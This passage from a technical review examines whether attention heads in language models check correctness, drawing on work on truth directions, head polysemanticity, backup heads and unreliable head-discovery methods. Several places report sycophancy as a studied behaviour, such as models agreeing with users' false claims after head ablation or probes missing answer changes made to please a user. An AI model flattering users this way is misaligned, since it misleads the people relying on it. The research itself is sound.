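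Since each feature writes only one direction, the method can split a single transformation into many features. A head that can copy any colour may need a separate feature for each colour, all with the same attention pattern. Jermyn and colleagues found groups of features with nearly identical loadings, including groups for induction. The group sizes varied smoothly over a wide range, although the researchers had expected small groups for simple associations and large ones for copying. The number of features is therefore weak evidence of how many separate transformations there are.

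Comparing the directions written within a group would be more informative. Even a fixed signal might appear as several features, such as one for fruit and one for animals, but these would write nearly the same direction. If the head transforms each attribute, the features should write different directions.

There is also evidence that analysing one head at a time misses part of the signal. When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. A correctness signal may likewise be spread over several heads, so no single head stands out in a patching experiment.

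### Do the signals match across topics?

If a head writes a fixed signal, its outputs for true and false statements should differ along the same direction whatever the topic. Research on truth directions, the directions in a model's activations that separate true from false statements, is relevant, but most of it measures the whole residual stream, so its results can reflect signals from feed-forward blocks as well as from heads.

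Across the twelve models Pandey measured, 40% to 87% of the heads that responded most to false statements were also among those that responded most to a user's mistaken claim. The cosine between the directions the heads wrote in the two tasks ranged from 0.43 to 0.81 across models. Unrelated directions in spaces with this many dimensions have a cosine near zero, so the two directions clearly share a component. But with a cosine of 0.43, only about 18% of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

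On prompts about opinions with no correct answer, many of the same heads responded but wrote in a nearly perpendicular direction. These heads therefore do not write one fixed vector for every kind of agreement or conflict. The copied-verdict account fits Gemma-2-2B best, since its heads seem to pass on a result from earlier layers.

That model does not seem to need these heads to judge an isolated statement. Setting their outputs to zero raised its agreement with users' false claims from 28% to 81% but left its accuracy on factual statements at about 70%.

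In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) compared sentences such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." Vicidomini measured at the final full stop, which is the same token in both sentences, so any difference there must have come from earlier positions through attention. Across 14 models, attention contributed more to the truth signal than the feed-forward blocks did in the layer where truth was easiest to read. One layer later, the feed-forward block worked against the signal.

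A single direction scored 0.94 on familiar facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.64 on a mixture of two fact collections, while a probe that could use all the dimensions scored 0.84. The best direction therefore depends on the kind of fact.

Negation caused a more serious problem. A direction from affirmative sentences scored 0.08 on negated ones, so it was almost always backwards. When the data contained both kinds of sentence, the leading component of the differences mainly represented whether a sentence was negated. This is another reason not to assume that the leading component of a head's output represents truth.

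The truth direction also changes with the layer and the prompt. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models. Truth became readable in early layers for simple facts and in much later layers for arithmetic. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on two-step sums transferred poorly to simple facts, but scored 0.96 on those facts when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct.

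This fits the results for Haiku, whose prompts also asked for a verdict and whose concordance heads responded to both colours and sums. Asking for a verdict may lead a model to represent different kinds of correctness in a common form. Alternatively, the probe may just detect that the model is about to output "yes" or "no" at the last token. The common form had limits in any case, since a probe trained on counting cities in lists of two scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82.

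Other studies disagree about how general truth directions are. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one task generally fail on others, and that probes for different tasks use nearly separate sets of dimensions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that more capable models represent truth more consistently when a statement is negated, and reports some transfer of probes from simple statements to question answering.

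Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models contain both general and specific truth directions. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well among definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. These probes almost completely failed to detect when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user, but a probe trained on all the types together worked on every one.

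Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers compare directions. An ordinary cosine gives equal weight to dimensions in which the activations hardly vary. Ying and colleagues weighted the comparison by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\cos_{\Sigma}(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Two probes can therefore look nearly perpendicular and still classify statements in much the same way. Pandey's cosines could be misleading for the same reason.

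A probe direction that works on every topic may still not be one that the model uses. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions, most domain-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, while the general direction slightly reduced it. They suggest that a general probe may combine several specific directions. If so, a probe could succeed on colours, sums and historical dates even when the heads write a different signal for each.

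## Evidence on generality from ordinary text and from tests of the methods

Researchers named most of the heads described so far for their behavior on a narrow set of prompts, so the heads may do something quite different on other text. Researchers might also have found different heads with a different search method.

HeadVis, a tool Luger and colleagues released in May 2026, addresses the first of these problems. It shows where a head attends across a large sample of ordinary text, sorted by attention strength. Users can then split a single attention score, or what the head writes, into contributions from features. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head's behaviour on a narrow task rarely matches its behaviour overall, and that the difference can be hard to describe. They base this on earlier work and a few detailed case studies in Claude 3.5 Haiku, not on a count across the model's heads.

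### A head with three unrelated jobs

One early-layer head, which Anthropic had previously studied as part of how Haiku tracks line width, attends from one line break to the previous one. With help from character-counting heads in the layer before, it computes the line's length.

On ordinary text, the same head also joins the two tokens of a year, attending from "776" to "1" in 1776, and the pieces of long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". These two behaviours and the one already described cover most of the examples the researchers looked at.

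To see whether the head treats the three cases differently, Luger and colleagues collected its queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where it wrote most strongly. Principal component analysis separated the three behaviours into clusters in each set of vectors. They use this analysis only to suggest hypotheses, because directions with high variance need not affect attention.

The year behaviour also has an unexpected limit. When the researchers changed the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, even though Haiku splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way. The feature attributions pair "1" with the three digits after it, and like the attention patterns, they had shown no sign of a cut-off. The researchers give no reason for it.

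The same could be true of the heads that check sums. Running them on a few hundred sums would show where the behaviour stops.

Heads with several unrelated functions are called polysemantic, and they seem to be common. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to examine every head in GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90% are polysemantic. The figure depends on how finely one divides functions, which is a matter of judgment.

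Polysemantic heads make ablation harder to interpret. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a survey, notes that switching off such a head disrupts all its functions at once, and that the problem appears to get worse in larger models. If a concordance head also joined the pieces of words, disabling it could lower accuracy by damaging the model's reading of a statement, even if the check itself mattered little. Steering particular features in the head's queries, as Kamath and colleagues did in the banana prompts, is less affected by this problem.

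### The answer-selection head

Luger and colleagues also examined a head that reads "correct answer" features in multiple-choice questions. None of the passages where it attends most strongly contains such a question, which is unsurprising because they are rare in ordinary text. This time, principal component analysis gave one continuous cloud with no clusters.

In every example analysed, the head's OV circuit copied the content of the attended position. Its QK circuit matched key features for content that the model had marked as relevant with query features indicating that the model was about to produce that content. This happened in a multiple-choice question, a text about classifying sentiment and a dialogue between two speakers.

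Different features were active in each case, so the head could have one general function or many separate functions of the same form. To investigate, the researchers took pairs of features $f_a$ and $f_b$ and compared their directions after multiplication by the head's key weights:

$$\cos\left(W_K f_a,\; W_K f_b\right)$$

If this value is close to 1, any query that attends to one feature also tends to attend to the other. The features closest to "correct answer" by this measure were other markers of relevant content, many of them from outside multiple choice. They were nearly perpendicular to "correct answer" in the residual stream, so the similarity comes from the head's weights. The query side gave a similar result. In the line-width head, by contrast, the closest matches for a year feature were all about years.

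Compressing thousands of dimensions into the few that a head uses will bring some features together by chance, but features with related meanings wouldn't be more likely than others to come together this way. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that the head has a single broad function.

Luger and colleagues make the same guess but are not fully convinced, partly because they looked at only a handful of examples. A more serious problem is that nobody has described the function precisely enough to test. With a precise description, a person or another model could check the examples for exceptions. "Relevant content" is too loose for this, since almost any token a model is about to repeat could count as relevant.

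If the guess is right, this head has no special connection with correctness. "Correct answer" is one of many markers that it can read.

Small translation models also have heads that serve more than one purpose. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) describes a head in EuroLLM 1.7B that attends strongly along the same relation between words whether the translation depends on formality or on inflection. Changing its attention made no notable difference to accuracy, so the pattern is not evidence that the model needs this head. Redirecting the attention of other heads did improve accuracy on several relations.

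### A head that attends to the odd one out

The case most relevant to correctness is a middle-layer head that attends mainly between places, people and teams. In one passage, it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", although Kidd is better known as a Net. Luger and colleagues therefore suspected that the head avoids pairs that belong together. In sentences they wrote themselves, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi but not to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid, and from "Europe" to Zambia, the only non-European country listed.

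They then generated 185 sentences that say five named cities are all in one country, when only four of them are. An invented example is "Lyon, Nice, Osaka, Lille and Paris are all cities in France". In 98% of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. A head that ignored the relation would do this about 20% of the time.

The head's weights show how this works. The researchers computed its query for each country and its key for each city, and subtracted the average query and the average key. They then measured the cosine between the two:

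| Pair | Mean cosine between query and key |
|---|---|
| Country and its own cities | −0.47 |
| Country and cities elsewhere | +0.01 |

In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a mean cosine of +0.17, so they are already somewhat similar before the head compares them. The head's weights reverse the sign, which is close to the reversed matching test described in the section on weights. The head gives the French cities low scores, so Osaka's score is higher than theirs and it gets more attention, without the head having to detect that Osaka is foreign.

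Luger and colleagues call this behaviour same-set suppression. It is a test for mismatch that relies on stored knowledge, because the sentence does not include the country each city is in. The study does not trace what the head writes or whether later layers use it, so it is unknown whether the head meets the second condition for checking a property, that Haiku relies on it to identify such a sentence as false.

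Every list also contained a foreign city, so the 98% result shows which city gets the most attention but not whether attention to the list falls when all five cities belong. Lists without a foreign city would have been a useful control.

Some evidence on this point comes from a passage of ordinary text that describes a trip to Zambia and later mentions Ivory Coast. At "Ivory", the head put 0.87 of its attention on "a" in "we've had a real laugh", which has no obvious connection with either country. Feature attribution showed that a Zambia-related feature was active at "a" and interacted with an Ivory Coast feature in the query, raising the attention score.

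When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell to 0.08, and with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, it fell to 0.10. The median for the 51 other African countries was 0.27. A matching country therefore removes most of the attention, even though the token at the other end is the same. But 0.27 is far below the original attention of 0.87, so a mismatch alone does not explain why that attention was so strong.

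The Zambia feature had reached "a" through an earlier head, which attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and wrote Zambia-related features. The later head's attention patterns are hard to read because they depend on what earlier layers have added to a position, which may have little to do with the word there.

The head's full function is unknown. Some of the passages where it attends strongly do not involve places, and in others it attends between places in the same region with no odd one out. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what the head does with places.

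We also don't know whether this head responds to other kinds of conflict. It resembles the discordance heads in the banana prompts, but Luger and colleagues do not report testing it on colours or sums. Anyone with access to Haiku's internals could measure how this head responds to the banana prompts and how the discordance heads respond to the city sentences.

### Why single heads are hard to interpret

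These cases show several obstacles to determining what a head can check. One obstacle is that some heads are polysemantic, although Luger and colleagues point out that a head can do several jobs without help from other heads. A head can write many directions, so the line-width head could write a different one for each job, whereas a neuron in a feed-forward block always writes the same direction and later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart.

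The reverse problem is a function spread over several heads, which researchers call attention superposition. Luger and colleagues suspect that it occurs but know of no confirmed example in a real large language model. They would want to see a behaviour that is hard to understand from any one head but clear from several together. Toy models show forms of superposition, but it's unclear whether real heads work the same way. Jermyn and colleagues found that features confined to one head are less efficient and harder to interpret, which is indirect evidence that real heads might.

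*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) reports something close to an example. Its method splits each weight matrix into a sum of parts, each built from a single pair of directions. Training favours parts that matter on few inputs. It also requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when the method removes the parts that don't matter on a given input, even in the combinations most likely to change that output. In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the method split the attention layers into interpretable parts that span several heads.

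This is good evidence that some functions in this language model do not correspond to individual heads. It is not quite the evidence Luger and colleagues asked for, because a part can span several heads that are each easy to interpret. The model is also tiny by current standards.

Researchers can readily interpret a function that uses one or a few of the products in a head's score, but some functions may need many dimensions. Luger and colleagues think most functions might need only two to six, but that some might need nearly all of a head's dimensions. They suggest the answer-selection head as a possible example.

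The remaining obstacle is competition among keys. Suppose the odd-one-out head gives a home city a score of −3, a foreign city 0 and an attention sink −1. In a list of four home cities and one foreign city, each home city gets 3% of the attention. If a fifth home city replaces the foreign one, each gets 8%, although the scores of the original four have not changed. Analyzing any one pair would not explain the increase.

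### Backup heads

Another problem with switching heads off is that other heads may make up for the loss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in GPT-2 Small on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Removing the three heads that normally copy that name to the output lowered the model's margin in favour of the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of eight known backup heads roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68.

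To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure how much more a head matters once the main heads are gone:

$$\text{growth}_u = \mathcal{E}\left(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}\right) - \mathcal{E}\left(z_{\varnothing} - z_{\{u\}}\right)$$

Here $z$ is the model's output after the researchers remove the heads in the subscript, $S$ is the set of main heads, $u$ is the candidate, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change. This score identified the eight backups with an accuracy of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the backups are specific to the heads they replace.

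The method is less precise elsewhere. Across twelve tests on four kinds of head, the rank correlation between this growth and how much a head repaired the loss averaged only 0.12, though it was positive in eleven tests.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backup components are inactive until another component fails. Their main experiments are directly relevant to correctness because the models had to judge whether factual statements were true or false. In each of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two feed-forward neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict.

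Instead of switching these neurons off, the researchers varied their activations gradually. For a statement and its partner with the opposite truth value, let $m$ be the midpoint of a neuron's two activations and $\Delta$ the partner's activation minus the statement's own. They set the activation to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal value, at $-1$ it has its partner's value, and at 0 it doesn't distinguish the two. They then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution $E$ followed a roughly straight line:

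$$E(\lambda) = \text{baseline} + \gamma\lambda$$

In 52 cases $\gamma$ was negative, so the component supported the verdict more, or opposed it less, as the neuron's signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these components counterweights. Seven of the ten heads they could test on the names task in GPT-2 Small also followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. The proportion of counterweights among the 81 components may not be typical, because the researchers chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood.

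The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A component with a negative $\gamma$ can still support the right answer in the intact model if its baseline is high enough, as the backup heads in GPT-2 Small do. Gong and colleagues also found that removing more of the main heads made the backup heads respond more, which fits a gradual response better than an all-or-nothing one.

Ahmad and colleagues' formula also shows a problem with setting activations to zero. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. Zero is further in the "false" direction than 3, so the ablation reverses the signal on the true statement, and on the false statement it makes the signal four times as strong instead of removing it.

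A small effect from ablation is therefore weak evidence that a head doesn't matter, including for the existence questions in the list experiments. Haiku's concordance and discordance heads could also compensate for each other, since both carry information about the same relation. A large effect, as in the CountDown model, is more informative.

### Different scores find different heads

Studies of other kinds of model suggest that the search method strongly affects which heads researchers find. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) examined models that read images as well as text. To find "visual heads" in these models, researchers often rank heads by how much attention they give to the part of an image that a question is about.

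Kadir and Sonntag ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B in twelve ways. They varied the collection of images, the type of query ("Find the truck" or a question about the contents of a numbered panel) and the attention source, meaning the tokens whose attention they measured. The source was the last token of the prompt, the words of the query or the generated answer. They then compared the top 100 heads:

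| What changed | Median number of heads shared | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except the sample of data | not reported | 96–99 |
| Collection of images | 84 | 78–91 |
| Type of query | 55 | 35–79 |
| Attention source | 49 | 36–79 |

A ranking can thus be almost perfectly repeatable and still depend heavily on a choice that few readers would notice.

Which tokens the researchers used to find the heads also affected whether the model needed them. Stopping a set of heads from attending to the image hurt performance if the researchers had found the set using attention from the words of the query, but not if they had used attention from the last token. For the most important set, blocking this attention only at the question and answer options did as much damage as blocking it everywhere, while blocking it only at the last token did none.

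This is a reason to be cautious about studies of correctness in text models, because many of them examine only the last token, as the ablations on the existence questions did.

Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, found a similar problem in three audio models. The models heard six people speak in turn and had to describe what one of them talked about. Das ranked heads once by how much attention they gave to that speaker, and once by what share of their attention to the audio went to that speaker. The top 100 heads in each ranking had 69 in common in Qwen2-Audio, 37 in SALMONN and only 4 in Ultravox.

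### Random heads are an unreliable comparison

Researchers usually show that the heads they have found are special by comparing them with random heads. Das tested how much this comparison depends on the choice of random heads, by redirecting the attention of selected heads to one speaker and measuring how often the model then described that speaker. In Ultravox, the success rate ranged from 0.8% to 65.0% across five random sets of 29 heads, matched with one another in the number of heads per layer. In Qwen2-Audio, it ranged only from 13.3% to 15.8% across five sets of 34 heads.

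The same heads can therefore look special or ordinary depending on which random set is used, and researchers can't tell in advance how reliable a single set will be for a given model. Larger sets don't reliably fix this, since the range narrowed as set size increased in Ultravox but widened in Qwen2-Audio.

Kadir and Sonntag found the same instability when they redirected attention to parts of an image. They measured how much more probable the right answer was when they directed the heads to the right region rather than a wrong one. Individual random sets of heads, matched by layer, scored from −0.34 to +0.84, and none of the twelve sets of visual heads did significantly better than its random sets. But when they blocked attention to the image instead, random sets had almost no effect, so that test could identify heads the model depends on.

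Das also measured where the redirected attention came from. At a strength where the effect in Ultravox had levelled off, only 17% came from the other speakers, about 42% from the words of the prompt, and 41% from the attention sink. In a head that checks a property, taking attention from the sink would make the head write more even if the comparison did not cause the increase. The same caution applies to experiments that multiply attention weights, as the addition study did.

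These are different kinds of model, and finding a speaker or a region is a different task from judging a statement, so the exact figures don't carry over to heads that check correctness. The instability probably isn't limited to images and sound, though, because the models contain a language model that does much of the processing. When Das chose 100 heads using only a text model and a written version of the speaker task, the same heads redirected the audio models in 81% to 95% of trials.

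The methods are also similar to those used on text. The addition study compared its consistency heads with only one random set, and which heads disabled the CountDown check depended on how the researchers ranked them. Repeating such experiments with many random sets from the same layers would show how specific the results are. Changing the prompt and token position used in the search would show whether it finds the same heads again.

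Even a reliable method may not find the same heads in another model, as the number-comparison experiments suggest.

### Models released in 2026

As of December 2026, no public study appears to have identified individual heads that check correctness in a model released that year. The closest work either studies another task or does not isolate individual heads.

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tests ten models, including Qwen 3.5. In its prompts, a user states a false claim, for example as a belief, and asks whether the user holds it. All ten models gave the claim more attention on average when they answered incorrectly, and the difference was significant in nine. But the study averages attention over every head and layer, which could hide cases where some heads attend more to a false claim and others attend less, as concordance and discordance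 heads would.

Kadir and Sonntag tested Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B, but only for visual heads. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares Gemma 4 12B with people on everyday reasoning. It also sorts the heads of five open models by whether each head responds to a problem's content or to its abstract form, not by whether it checks an answer.

Several other papers from 2026 link heads to correctness in a weaker sense. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* predicts whether a model's answer is right from how widely each head spreads its attention. A wider spread means an error is more likely. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* finds that the outputs of some heads differ between correct and incorrect reasoning. *CASS-RTL* looks for "correctness sensitive" heads in models that write code for hardware, and uses them to steer the model towards working code.

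These signals could help catch errors, but a head can predict an error without testing for one. For example, its attention may spread out because the question is hard and the text gives no clear answer. To show that the head performs a check, researchers would need to identify the two things it compares and change the relation between them.

Tools for such work are now available for newer models. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced public HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, including Qwen 3.5 0.8B. Luger and colleagues confirmed same-set suppression by entering their own sentences, which the open-source version of HeadVis does not allow. But these models' weights are public, so researchers could run the 185 city sentences on them with their own code.
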